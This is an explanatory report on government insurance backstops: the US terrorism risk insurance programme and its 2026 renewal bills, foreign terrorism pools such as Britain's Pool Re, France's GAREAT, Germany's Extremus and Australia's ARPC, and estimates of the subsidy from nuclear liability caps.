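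### How renewals moved losses to insurers

Congress has renewed the programme four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. The table applies the rules from different years to the same insurer, with $1 billion of premiums and $1 billion of losses.

| Rules in force | Deductible | Federal share above it | Programme trigger | Insurer bears | Treasury pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, under the original Act | 7% | 90% | None | $163 million | $837 million |
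| 2005, under the original Act | 15% | 90% | None | $235 million | $765 million |
| 2007, after the first renewal | 20% | 85% | $100 million | $320 million | $680 million |
| 2008, after the second renewal | 20% | 85% | $100 million | $320 million | $680 million |
| 2020, after the third and fourth renewals | 20% | 80% | $200 million | $360 million | $640 million |

Insurers' share of this loss has more than doubled, but most of the increase came early. The original Act raised the deductible every year, and the 2005 renewal raised it further, added a trigger and dropped several types of insurance from the programme.

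The 2007 renewal did not change how a loss is initially divided, but it made the later repayment faster and larger. It also extended the programme to attacks by domestic terrorists, which the original Act excluded. The Congressional Research Service calls this the only expansion of the programme since it began.

Congress let the programme expire at the end of 2014 and revived it 12 days later. The 2015 law phased in the present trigger and federal share by 2020. It also raised the aggregate retention amount from $27.5 billion to $37.5 billion in steps and then tied that amount to insurers' deductibles. The 2019 renewal changed little except the expiry date, which it moved to the end of 2027.

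The government's share of a given loss tends to fall even when Congress leaves the percentages alone, because the deductible rises with premiums. Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) gives growing premiums as one reason that federal exposure has shrunk. If our insurer's premiums doubled to $2 billion, it would bear $520 million of a $1 billion loss instead of $360 million. Eligible premiums of $500 billion, about 60% more than in 2024, would bring the industry's combined deductible to $100 billion, equal to the cap, which does not rise with premiums. An attack that spread its losses evenly across all insurers would then bring no federal payment, whatever its size. Losses from real attacks are more concentrated, but the Congressional Research Service warns that if the private share keeps rising, the programme could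 end up sharing very little risk.

The Treasury estimates that insurers collected $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2023, and so far they have not had to pay for a certified attack. Insurers were free to spend those premiums on other claims, expenses and dividends, so the money has not been set aside for future victims. But the total is larger than the inflation-adjusted cost of September 11, so it is reasonable to ask why the Treasury charges nothing for its part of the risk.

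Many customers have bought terrorism cover although the law doesn't require them to. Estimates of the share of policyholders who have it range from about 60% to nearly 80%, depending on the measure. Lenders' requirements and price explain some of this. Insurers provide roughly a third of the cover within broader policies at no separate charge, as they did before 2001.

The programme hasn't produced the private market that Congress hoped would replace it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that without a federal backstop, insurers would probably limit their cover or leave some markets. Its evidence came partly from the industry, which benefits from free reinsurance, but insurers' withdrawal in 2001 supports the conclusion.

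### The 2026 renewal

The programme's expiry at the end of 2027 affects contracts well before that date, because a one-year policy that begins in mid-2027 runs into 2028. BOMA International (2026), a trade association for owners and managers of commercial buildings, says insurers may warn customers in 2027 that their terrorism cover will stop at the end of the year. It also says the 12-day lapse in 2015 slowed new financing and put borrowers in technical default on their loans, though it doesn't say how many. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record, the Mortgage Bankers Association puts outstanding commercial property debt at $5.02 trillion.

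The House passed a renewal bill, H.R. 7128, on June 29, 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) reports a vote of 373 to 15. The bill would extend the programme to the end of 2034 and keep the current deductible, trigger and federal share. It would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029.

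The U.S. House of Representatives' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska introduced it in January, would have raised the minimum to $25 million. The final figure roughly matches inflation since 2002. Neither increase would save much federal money, because the Treasury pays nothing unless the year's losses exceed the $200 million trigger. A higher minimum would mainly affect how private policies treat small attacks. It could also keep the combined losses from a series of small attacks from reaching the trigger, since only losses from certified attacks count.

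The House bill's larger change is to set deadlines for certification. The Treasury would have to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and reach a decision within 90 days of the announcement. If it lacked enough information, it could extend the review to a year after the damage occurred. After the deadline, the Secretary could no longer certify the attack.

This would help insurers after an obvious attack, but it might not have helped them in Boston. The time limit starts only when the Secretary opens a review, which the bill doesn't require. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to announce a formal decision not to certify, although the Treasury would have to explain in its report to Congress why a review had ended without one. The final deadline could be a particular problem for cyberattacks. If investigators needed 13 months to prove that a terrorist group had caused a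 blackout, the insurers would lose their federal reinsurance.

Senator David McCormick of Pennsylvania introduced the Senate's bill, S. 4395, in April. In its original form, the U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) also extended the programme to 2034 but left the certification rules unchanged. Both bills would give policyholders until 2031, instead of 2029, to repay the cost of an attack in 2026 or 2027, which would make the surcharge after a large attack easier to bear.

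The Senate Banking Committee approved S. 4395 by 24 votes to 0 in September, and the full Senate passed it by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The renewal was still incomplete because the House had passed a different bill. Both bills would extend the backstop for seven more years, but they differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Insurers' trade groups want Congress to settle on one text before the end of the year (Recamara, 2026, *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end*). In early October 2026, the existing law still applied and was due to expire at the end of 2027.

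## How other countries built terrorism pools

The US government charges insurers nothing for its terrorism backstop and has no fund set aside for an attack. Britain's terrorism reinsurer, Pool Re, has been collecting premiums since 1993. It reported a fund of £7.4 billion at the end of March 2026, and had by then paid the Treasury £2.37 billion for a guarantee it has never used (Pool Re, 2026). France and Australia also charge for their guarantees, but they differ from Britain in who must have cover and where the money is held before an attack.

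### Britain's Pool Re

In 1992 the Provisional IRA bombed the Baltic Exchange in the City of London. Reinsurers then stopped covering terrorist damage to commercial property, and insurers followed, according to *The Terrorism Pool Index 2026* (2026), a survey of national schemes by the insurance broker WTW. Trout notes that American insurers hardly reacted to attacks of this size before 2001.

British insurers and the Treasury set up Pool Re in 1993. On 24 April that year, a one-tonne bomb exploded in Bishopsgate, in the City of London. It cost Pool Re £262 million, which is still its largest claim.

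A business that wants terrorism cover buys it from its ordinary insurer. If the insurer belongs to Pool Re, it must offer the cover on every eligible policy and reinsure all of that risk with the pool. Pool Re is a mutual whose members include more than 100 insurers, captives and Lloyd's syndicates. In the year to March 2026 it earned £267 million in premiums for reinsuring £2.3 trillion of property and business income, or about £116 for every £1 million insured.

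The next table shows Pool Re's tower on 31 March 2026 and how it would divide the cost of two attacks. The table assumes that each attack uses up every member's retention, though a bomb in one city might not.

| Source of money, in order | Amount available | £5 billion attack | £20 billion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' retentions | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion |
| First part of Pool Re's fund | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion |
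| Catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion | £0.10 billion | £0.10 billion |
| Private reinsurance | £2.75 billion | £2.75 billion | £2.75 billion |
| Rest of the fund | £6.99 billion | £1.25 billion | £6.99 billion |
| Fees already paid to the Treasury | £2.37 billion | Nothing | £2.37 billion |
| Treasury loan | Unlimited | Nothing | £6.89 billion |

A catastrophe bond pays investors interest in return for the risk of losing their money if a specified disaster happens. Pool Re sold another £100 million of these bonds in April 2026.

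The Treasury's guarantee is a loan facility. Repaying £6.89 billion from premiums at their present level would take Pool Re about 26 years, even with no interest and no further claims. Pool Re says about £13 billion would go towards claims before taxpayers had to contribute, but this includes £2.37 billion in fees that the Treasury has already received. After the £20 billion attack, the Treasury would have to provide £9.3 billion in all.

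Unlike the American programme, the guarantee has no expiry date. Pool Re's *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024) says that the Treasury reviews the scheme every five years and must consent to certain changes. Insurance Insider's *Unlimited guarantee retained for Pool Re as members back Treasury findings* reported that one review kept the guarantee unlimited because the Treasury thought the pool could not work well without it. In return, Pool Re has agreed to look for ways to move risk back to private insurers.

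It has made some progress. Members' combined retention rose from £275 million to £452 million in April 2025 and to £536 million a year later. But the old £275 million limit applied to each attack, with a yearly limit of £450 million, while the new retention applies to the year as a whole. Members now bear nearly twice as much of a single large attack, but only 19% more in a year with several.

Pool Re first bought private reinsurance in 2015. By 2019 it had £2.3 billion of cover, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Its cover has since risen about 20%, to £2.75 billion, which is probably less than inflation over those seven years.

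### What the Treasury charges

Pool Re pays the Treasury half of its premiums and a quarter of its surplus. In the year to March 2026, these payments were £131.9 million and £101.2 million. The total, £233.1 million, was 87% of what Pool Re earned in premiums. It could afford this because its investments made £493.5 million.

The charge therefore depends partly on financial markets. If bond prices rise, Pool Re's surplus rises and it pays more for the guarantee, even if the risk of terrorism hasn't changed.

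The fee also looks high compared with the price of private reinsurance. Pool Re paid £52.2 million for its £2.75 billion of private cover, about 1.9% of the amount covered. At that rate, the £233.1 million fee would buy another £12 billion of cover. Private reinsurers start to pay once losses reach about £1 billion, while the Treasury pays only if losses pass £10.7 billion, which is far less likely.

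On the other hand, only the Treasury offers unlimited cover, and reinsurers probably wouldn't sell another £12 billion at the same price. The Treasury would also have to return all its past fees before it lent Pool Re anything. The fee is therefore partly a deposit that the Treasury keeps if no very large attack happens.

Charging in advance changes who pays. All commercial policyholders would pay the American surcharge, but in Britain most of the money would come from businesses that had bought cover in earlier years. Some of those businesses have paid for decades without a claim, while their insurers received £597 million in dividends from Pool Re between 2016 and 2025.

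Denmark's scheme for nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks is closer to the American one. The state would lend up to 15.9 billion kroner (in 2022 terms) to compensate victims, then recover it through a 5% charge on insurance premiums.

### Attacks that leave buildings undamaged

Pool Re began as cover for bomb damage, but a terrorist attack can also close businesses that it doesn't damage, as happened after the Boston Marathon bombing. Pool Re now reinsures the income lost in such closures, which insurers call non-damage business interruption. The Treasury has confirmed that a hoax may also qualify.

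Few businesses had bought this cover, so in 2026 Pool Re cut the price by 60% and lowered the amount insurers must bear. It also relaxed a rule so that small firms can now buy this cover for terrorism even if their policies wouldn't pay for similar closures from other causes. Private reinsurers are more cautious, and their share of these losses is limited to £25 million.

Pool Re also covers physical damage that terrorists cause by computer, such as a fire started by hacking a factory's controls. It excludes lost data and money, which private cyber insurers cover, so it leaves out many of the losses from a widespread software fault. The pool covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, which American property policies often exclude.

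The attacker's motive matters in Britain too. The Treasury must certify an attack, and its guidance requires a connection to an organisation that uses force or violence to influence or overthrow a government. An attack by one person acting alone can qualify, but only if it has such a connection.

The British Treasury, unlike its American counterpart, has certified small attacks. On 23 March 2026, a fire at a synagogue in north London destroyed or damaged three ambulances and damaged the building. The Treasury certified the attack before Pool Re published its annual report in July. A claim that appears to come from this attack was too small to cost Pool Re anything, but it counted towards the insurer's retention for the year.

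### France, Germany and Australia

Since 1986, French insurers have had to include terrorism in their property policies. Nobody has to insure a building against fire, but anyone who does gets terrorism cover as well. When reinsurers withdrew after September 11, German and American insurers excluded terrorism from their policies. French insurers couldn't do this, so they formed a pool called GAREAT, with a separate section for properties insured for more than €20 million.

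In that section, insurers pay the first €500 million of losses in a year. Private reinsurers and bondholders pay the next €2.3 billion. The state-owned reinsurer, Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR), covers everything above that, with no limit.

GAREAT keeps no fund. Each year it returns to its members any premiums left after it pays for reinsurance, claims and expenses. Members can save this money for a future attack, but they don't have to. GAREAT does pay CCR in advance. Atlas Magazine's *Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR)* (2026) reports that terrorism cover brought in 4.6% of CCR's €1.878 billion turnover in 2025, or about €86 million.

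The pool's claims have been small, at about €35 million since 2002, including reserves for unpaid claims. They stayed low despite the attacks in Paris and Nice because those attacks mainly killed and injured people, and a separate public fund, paid for by a levy on property policies, compensated the victims.

Germany chose a voluntary system. In 2002, seventeen insurers and reinsurers founded Extremus, a specialist company that sells terrorism policies directly to large businesses. It bears the first €30 million of losses and has €2.5 billion of reinsurance. The government guarantees another €5.98 billion a year. No client can claim more than €1.5 billion.

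Until recently, the German government renewed this guarantee for only two or three years at a time. Before it extended the guarantee to the end of 2024, the approaching deadline had created significant uncertainty for buyers, according to StrategicRISK's *The German terrorism risk backstop has been given state backing*. The present guarantee began in January 2025 and lasts five years. Before agreeing to it, the finance ministry considered making terrorism insurance compulsory, creating a state reinsurer, or simply compensating victims after an attack, but it decided to keep Extremus.

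The largest claim Extremus has paid came from an attack that turned out not to be terrorism. In April 2017, three bombs exploded beside the Borussia Dortmund football team's bus. The bomber had bet that the club's share price would fall. Extremus still paid €680,000 for refunds and other costs, because the stadium's policy covered terrorist threats and the danger seemed real when the club postponed a match. Extremus would have paid nothing if the cover had depended on the bomber's actual motive.

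In 2003, Australia set up a public reinsurer, now called the Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC). If the government declares an attack a terrorist incident, the law cancels any terrorism exclusion in an eligible commercial property policy. Insurers must then pay, but they can decide beforehand whether to reinsure the risk with ARPC, and almost all do.

After insurers bear their retentions, which total at most A$200 million a year, ARPC pays the next A$350 million. Private reinsurers cover A$2.15 billion, and ARPC has another A$1.16 billion of its own. The government guarantees up to A$10 billion more, for a fee from ARPC. The government has declared two terrorist incidents, the 2014 siege in Martin Place, Sydney, and the December 2025 attack at Bondi Beach. Insurers paid for the first within their retentions, and they were still assessing losses from the second in January 2026.

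Governments would pay very different amounts under these arrangements. The table shows who would pay for 10 billion of covered losses from one attack, in each country's own currency.

| Billions, local currency | Insurers | Pool's own money | Private reinsurers and bondholders | Government | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.45 | 6.70 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |
| France, large properties | 0.50 | 0 | 2.30 | 7.20 | 0 |
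| Germany | 0 | 0.03 | 2.50 | 5.98 | 1.49 |
| Australia | 0.20 | 1.51 | 2.15 | 6.14 | 0 |

If terrorism caused a $10 billion loss, Britain's government would pay nothing because Pool Re has built up reserves for more than 30 years. In the United States, insurers would probably bear most or all of such a loss through their deductibles, unless it fell mainly on small insurers or captives.

The main rules compare as follows.

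| | Must a property policy include terrorism? | Who bears the first losses? | Does the government charge in advance? | Limit on public money | Claims paid by the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | Insurers, up to £536 million a year | Yes | None | £634 million |
| France | Yes | Insurers, €500 million for large properties | Yes | None | About €35 million, including reserves |
| Germany | No | Extremus, €30 million | WTW gives no fee | €5.98 billion a year | Less than €1 million |
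| Australia | Yes, for eligible commercial property | Insurers, up to A$200 million a year | Yes | A$10 billion | None |
| United States | No, but insurers must offer it | Each insurer, up to 20% of its eligible premiums | No | $100 billion a year, including insurers' share | None |

No attack has yet cost enough for any of these five governments to pay under its guarantee.

### What compulsion changes

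Where terrorism cover is voluntary, many businesses go without it. Pool Re found that 19 out of 20 small and medium-sized British firms have no terrorism cover in their commercial insurance. Some don't realise this. If the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism, their insurers can refuse claims they would have paid after an ordinary fire.

German demand also fell short of expectations. After September 11, forecasters expected Extremus to collect €500 million or more a year in premiums, but it took in just over €100 million in 2003, its best year. Insurance Journal (2005) reported that Extremus had 1,070 corporate customers. American take-up is between about 60% and 80%. The British and American figures cover different kinds of business, so the gap between the two countries is probably smaller than it looks. In France, take-up among businesses with property insurance is close to 100% because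 the law requires it.

Compulsion also prevents adverse selection, but it can make safer customers subsidise riskier ones. Suppose a country has 100 office buildings in its capital, each with an expected terrorism loss of £10,000 a year, and 900 elsewhere with an expected loss of £100 each. A pool that charged everyone the same would need £1,090 a year per building to cover its expected losses. If cover were voluntary, owners outside the capital would probably drop out, and the price would rise to £10,000.

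Compulsory cover would keep the price at £1,090, but the 900 owners outside the capital would each pay £990 more than their risk justified. Together they would subsidise the capital's owners by £891,000 a year.

A pool can avoid much of this problem by charging more where the risk is higher. ARPC charges insurers 16% of the premium for property in the most densely populated postcodes, 5.3% in a middle group and 2.6% elsewhere. Pool Re now also bases its prices on the estimated risk of each insurer's whole portfolio.

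Trout writes that French regulators set terrorism rates nationally, while WTW reports that insurers set their own. The two sources may be describing different prices, because GAREAT charges insurers a rate based on the property's value, and insurers can then decide what to charge their customers.

France also shows that compulsory cover doesn't by itself give a pool a broad mix of risks. Every French property policy must cover terrorism, but members of the insurers' association have to pass only their large risks to GAREAT. About 95% of large risks end up in the pool, compared with about 14% of small and medium-sized ones. Insurers can find other reinsurance for smaller properties, so they may keep the safest ones out of GAREAT.

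Britain tries to prevent this kind of selection without making anyone buy insurance. A business that uses Pool Re for one eligible policy must use it for all of them, so it can't insure its London headquarters and leave out its warehouses. The rule doesn't stop businesses from going without terrorism cover entirely.

In April 2026, Pool Re began offering insurers a discount for including terrorism in standard policies for small firms at little or no extra cost. If most insurers accept, small firms will be covered by default, much as they are in France. Pool Re expects insurers to need six to nine months to start selling the new policies, so it is too early to judge the results.

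Compulsory terrorism insurance can discourage private insurers from offering cover. In Spain, a public insurer automatically covers most property insurance policyholders for terrorism and adds a surcharge to their premiums. Policyholders owe the surcharge even if they also buy terrorism cover privately, so private insurers rarely offer it. France avoided this by requiring private insurers to provide the cover and pay the first losses.

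## What backstops cost and what they change

No American reactor accident has cost more than the site's insurance, and no government in the last section has paid under its terrorism guarantee. But a promise is worth something before anyone claims on it, and a government that charges less than this subsidises whoever receives it. The yearly subsidy is:

Subsidy = expected payments − expected repayments + charge for risk − fees

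Suppose a government promises to pay a $1 billion loss that has a 1% chance of happening each year. Its expected payment is $10 million a year. A private insurer that kept $1 billion ready and wanted an 8% return would charge about $83 million, as in the shared-cause example in the first section. The extra $73 million is the charge for risk. If the government charges $20 million and recovers nothing afterwards, the subsidy is $63 million. Someone who ignored the charge for risk would conclude that the government was making a $10 million profit.

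A government can borrow after a loss, so it doesn't need to keep $1 billion ready, but taxpayers still bear the risk. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* makes this point about loan guarantees rather than insurance backstops. Official budget estimates of a guarantee's cost are usually lower than "fair-value" estimates, which approximate what a private guarantor would charge, because the official estimates leave out the extra burden of losses that arrive when the economy is already weak.

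A liability cap works the same way, except that accident victims provide the subsidy unless the public compensates them. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $40 billion accident, the American cap leaves $23.7 billion of the harm unpaid, or an expected $237,000 a year.

### Estimates of the nuclear subsidy

Nobody knows the chance of a $40 billion nuclear accident, so economists have had to infer it. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) fitted a smooth curve relating the size of an accident to its probability, based on the premiums insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. They used the curve to calculate the expected harm above the liability cap. They estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year under the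 old $560 million cap, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

In a comment on the article, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) pointed out that insurers pay the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large. Dubin and Rothwell had mistakenly assumed that insurers paid only for accidents with total damage below $160 million. This assumption attributes the whole premium to small accidents and so overstates the likelihood of accidents. In *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), Heyes and Liston-Heyes give corrected figures of $13.3 million before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

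Heyes and Liston-Heyes also applied the method to a reactor at Darlington in Ontario. Canada capped liability at C$75 million at the time. They tried ten combinations of damage and probability because experts disagreed widely about the worst accident. The table gives the subsidy in millions of Canadian dollars per reactor per year.

| Damage in the worst case | Chance of 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Chance of 1 in 100,000 a year |
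|---|---|---|
| C$1 billion | 0.67 | 1.37 |
| C$10 billion | 14.74 | 16.33 |
| C$20 billion | 31.44 | 33.36 |
| C$40 billion | 64.91 | 69.58 |
| C$100 billion | 164.20 | 208.35 |

The estimated subsidy depends almost entirely on the assumed size of the worst accident. Raising that size from C$1 billion to C$100 billion multiplies the subsidy by at least 150, while assuming the accident is ten times as likely usually adds less than 15%.

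These figures are hard to reconcile with their own assumptions. After expenses, insurers received C$87,500 a year for the Darlington reactor and would pay C$75 million for any accident that cost at least that much, so they can't have expected one more than about once in 860 reactor-years. But in the C$10 billion case with the lower probability, expected harm is C$10.4 million a year, so accidents above the cap would have to cost nearly C$9 billion each on average. In the same scenario, an accident of C$10 billion or more happens only once in a million years. Either almost every serious accident costs just under C$10 billion, or the very rare ones cost trillions. If the probability of an accident fell steadily as its cost rose from C$75 million to C$10 billion, the subsidy would be well below C$1 million. The American figures come from the same method and raise the same doubt, so the correction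 probably did not go far enough.

The Congressional Budget Office used engineering studies instead. Its *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) defines the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for the $10 billion of cover that the law then required. The office took accident probabilities from a federal study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and injuries and property damage from a simulated accident at Limerick, near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. The resulting subsidy was about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Even a subsidy ten times larger would add about 1% to that cost.

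This estimate also has an arithmetic problem. The Budget Office says a $500 billion accident would happen three times in 100 million years, which gives an expected cost of $15,000 a year, not the published $600,000. A rate of 1.2 in a million years would give $600,000. That rate is close to the upper limits on accident rates that the Budget Office quotes from the Surry study, so the stated rate may be wrong rather than the result. The Budget Office warned readers not to treat the result as a precise estimate of liability costs.

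Two older official estimates differ even more. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports in a fact sheet that the GAO put the subsidy at $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor per year in 1975 (in 2001 dollars). The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) later put it at roughly $30 million, according to Grist, an environmental magazine.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Liability cap | Subsidy per reactor per year |
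|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Premiums and an official worst case | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | The same | $7 billion | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | The same, with the insurance terms corrected | $560 million | $13.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | The same | $7 billion | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | Engineering studies of accidents | $10 billion | $600,000 |

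The estimates differ partly because of the law, since a higher cap leaves less harm uncovered, but more because of the evidence used. Insurers charged as if accidents were far more common than official studies estimated, so a method based on premiums gives a higher figure. Premiums are also weak evidence about very large accidents, because an insurer that pays at most $160 million doesn't need to know whether an accident would cost $10 billion or $100 billion.

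For today's 95 reactors, the Budget Office's figure would come to $57 million a year and the EIA's to nearly $3 billion. I put more weight on the lower end because the premium-based estimates contain errors and the cap is now higher, but the evidence doesn't rule out a subsidy of several million dollars per reactor. Other sources of electricity also impose costs that their owners don't pay. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite a study that estimated the environmental cost of Ontario's coal plants at 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a nuclear subsidy of less than one cent in most of their own scenarios.

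### What would happen without a cap?

These estimates compare an owner whose liability is capped with one that has full insurance. Heyes and Liston-Heyes acknowledge that they ignore whether anyone would sell such insurance. Without insurance or a cap, the owner would pay until it went bankrupt.

Geoffrey Rothwell, who co-wrote the 1990 estimate, later argued for this comparison. He concluded that the industry had received "no direct subsidy", according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. In his view, the Act gives victims more than ordinary liability law would.

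Suppose a company owns one reactor and has $10 billion to lose, and that each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a $40 billion accident. Without the Act, the owner's expected loss is $100,000 a year, and victims of an accident get $10.5 billion, including $500 million of insurance. Under the Act, victims get $16.3 billion, and the owner owes $165.9 million for an accident at its own reactor or any of the other 94. Its expected loss therefore rises to about $158,000 a year.

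An owner comes out ahead under the Act only if it has more than about $15.8 billion to lose, the size of the shared layer. Investors may still prefer the Act, because it replaces a small chance of ruin with a somewhat larger chance of a manageable bill. The example leaves out suppliers, whom victims might be able to sue without the Act, but it shows how people can disagree about whether the cap provides any subsidy.

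### Prices and take-up under the terrorism backstop

Better data exist for the American terrorism programme because insurers report their prices to the Treasury every year. When insurers charged separately for terrorism cover within a broader policy, the charge averaged between 2.3% and 2.8% of the premium from 2023 to 2025, according to the Federal Insurance Office.

The price without federal reinsurance is much harder to estimate. Some insurers sell standalone terrorism policies outside the programme. Excluding captives, the average policy inside the programme cost about $13,300 in 2025, and the average policy outside it cost about $37,400. The Treasury doesn't collect the coverage limits of policies outside the programme, so it says it can't tell whether they cost more because they lack federal reinsurance or because they cover more.

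The share of policies that include terrorism cover rose from 27% in 2003 to about 60% in 2006. The insurance broker Aon told the Treasury that the programme had cut the price of terrorism cover for property by about 80%. The backstop probably contributed, but there is no similar country without one to compare with, and the market was recovering from the shock of 2001 anyway. Congress was also raising insurers' deductibles during those years, which should have tended to reduce take-up if the market had depended entirely on federal money.

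Estimates of how much insurance includes terrorism cover depend heavily on the measure. In 2025, 76% of eligible policies included it, but those policies accounted for only 41% of total property limits, down from 51% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of liability limits with terrorism cover rose from 59% to 77%. Because these shares moved so far in opposite directions, it is risky to read much into any single year. The 41% is still a more useful guide than the 76% to who would pay after an attack on expensive buildings, because most policies are small.

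Insurers can't exclude terrorism from workers' compensation, so an insurer that feared an attack would have to turn employers away. Those employers would end up in the states' markets of last resort, whose share of premiums stayed between 4% and 6% from 2007 to 2024. This suggests insurers have been comfortable with the risk, although they had federal reinsurance throughout.

The Treasury also saw no disruption from the 2015 law, which gradually moved more of the loss to insurers. This is evidence that the backstop had been more generous than it needed to be, but much weaker evidence about the effects of removing the programme altogether. Coverage has become less secure when the programme was close to expiring. A coalition of insurance buyers told the Treasury that, during earlier renewals, some members had received policies whose terrorism cover would end automatically if the Act expired.

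### What investors thought

Supporters argue that the programme revived construction and lending. Brown, Cummins, Lewis and Wei (2004) tested whether investors agreed. They used an event study, which compares share prices on days with relevant news to the prices expected from the wider market's movements. The study covered thirteen events leading up to the Act and share prices in industries it was likely to affect, including banking, construction, property and insurance.

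Share prices in these industries mostly fell. The Act was at best neutral for property and liability insurers, perhaps because they could no longer decline to offer terrorism cover. For the other industries, Brown and colleagues suggested that the Act might have displaced better private solutions, or that investors now expected less federal help after an attack.

An event study measures investors' expectations on particular days, and only for companies with traded shares. It can't measure how much was built, and other news may have moved prices on the same days. Still, the result weakens the claim that the Act rescued the wider economy. If investors had believed that its absence was holding back a lot of profitable construction, shares in construction and property companies should have risen.

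### The cost to taxpayers

The Congressional Budget Office expects the House's renewal bill to reduce the deficit because, after most attacks, policyholders must repay more than the Treasury spends. The backstop can still be a large subsidy. If there is a 2% chance each year of a $30 billion attack and a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion attack, and losses divide as in the earlier table, the Treasury ends up $3.2 billion ahead after the smaller attack and $39.8 billion behind after the larger one, unless it chooses to recover the rest. On average it gains $24 million a year. But a private reinsurer would have to keep at least $39.8 billion available for the larger attack, and at 8% would charge about $3.2 billion a year for doing so.

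The probabilities are invented, and a government may reasonably put a much lower price on the risk than an investor would. The example shows only that the result can switch between a gain and a loss depending on whether the estimate includes a charge for risk. A forecast of average spending is therefore not enough to judge whether the programme is a good deal for taxpayers.

### Do guarantees displace private cover and weaken care?

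Critics object that a free guarantee drives out private reinsurers, who must charge for the same cover. An American insurer has no reason to buy reinsurance for the 80% of losses above its deductible that the Treasury covers for free, so it would buy cover only for the deductible and its own 20% share. Private terrorism reinsurance has grown since 2002, but the Federal Insurance Office reports that it has grown more slowly than reinsurance for natural catastrophes, which has no comparable federal programme.

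That gap is consistent with crowding out, but reinsurers may simply find hurricanes easier to model than terrorist attacks. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011) compared terrorism cover with ordinary property cover for American companies. They found that insurers diversified their terrorism business less, and attributed this to the government's free reinsurance. An insurer that bears only part of a very large loss has less reason to avoid concentrating its policies in one city. But demand for terrorism cover is itself concentrated in a few cities, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the programme from the effect of the risk.

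The other objection is that protected firms take less care. Heyes and Liston-Heyes distinguish several ways a liability cap could have this effect. A reactor's owner has less reason to prevent an accident, and once the damage has passed the cap, limiting further damage does not reduce what the owner owes. The cap also encourages companies to build more reactors. A vice-president of New Brunswick Power said in 1994 that his utility would not have built its Point Lepreau plant without a cap. He had an interest in saying so, and Japanese utilities built reactors without one.

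There is little direct evidence on whether backstops make companies less careful. Even with a cap on its liability, a reactor owner would lose its plant in a serious accident, and regulators inspect the plant whether or not the owner is liable. Serious accidents are too rare for researchers to tell whether a cap makes them more common. For terrorism, the owner of an office tower can hire guards but has little influence over whether anyone attacks the city. The greater danger is probably that cheap cover encourages companies to put too many people and too much property in likely targets, though none of the evidence here measures that effect.

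### Would governments pay anyway?

Defenders of backstops reply that critics wrongly assume the government would otherwise pay nothing. If a reactor accident or terrorist attack ruined thousands of people, the government would help them whether or not it had promised to. That expectation already creates charity hazard, as Trout notes. An unwritten guarantee therefore has many of the same drawbacks as a written one, but the government collects no fee for it and sets no deductible.

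The strength of this reply depends on how likely and how generous a rescue would be. Suppose that without a programme Congress might pay $60 billion after a $100 billion attack. The present programme would cost the Treasury $39.8 billion after the same attack, so it is cheaper on average only if the chance of such a rescue is greater than about two in three. After a smaller attack, the Treasury would recover everything it paid out, so the programme would be cheaper even if a rescue were unlikely.

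One explanation that Brown and colleagues offered for falling share prices is that the Act made investors expect less help from the government. If it is right, it supports the defenders, because it means investors were already counting on a rescue before Congress passed the Act, and expected that rescue to be more generous than the Act's terms.

But agreeing on terms beforehand doesn't stop a government from paying more later. Congress could still pay victims above the limits of both American programmes, so the written terms work more like a minimum than a maximum. They reduce the expected cost of a rescue if firms must bear a large first loss, or if the government collects money in advance, as Britain's does. A free guarantee with a low deductible would have little advantage over an unwritten one, apart from paying victims faster.

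### Why one guarantee ended and the other did not

Congress presented both programmes as ways to help a private market through a difficult period. It has since withdrawn the federal money for large commercial reactors, but it has renewed the terrorism programme four times.

The nuclear programme was designed to phase out its federal guarantee. As the industry grew, private insurance and, after the 1975 change, the owners' shared layer expanded and replaced federal money until the federal layer reached zero, so Congress never had to set an end date.

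Owners were also in a weak position to resist. They had already spent heavily on their plants, they needed a federal licence to run them, and they kept the liability cap, which mattered more to them than where the money below it came from. They were also used to paying something, because the government had charged about $90,000 a year to indemnify a large reactor. That fee covered the expected cost only if accidents used up the whole $500 million less than once in about 5,600 reactor-years.

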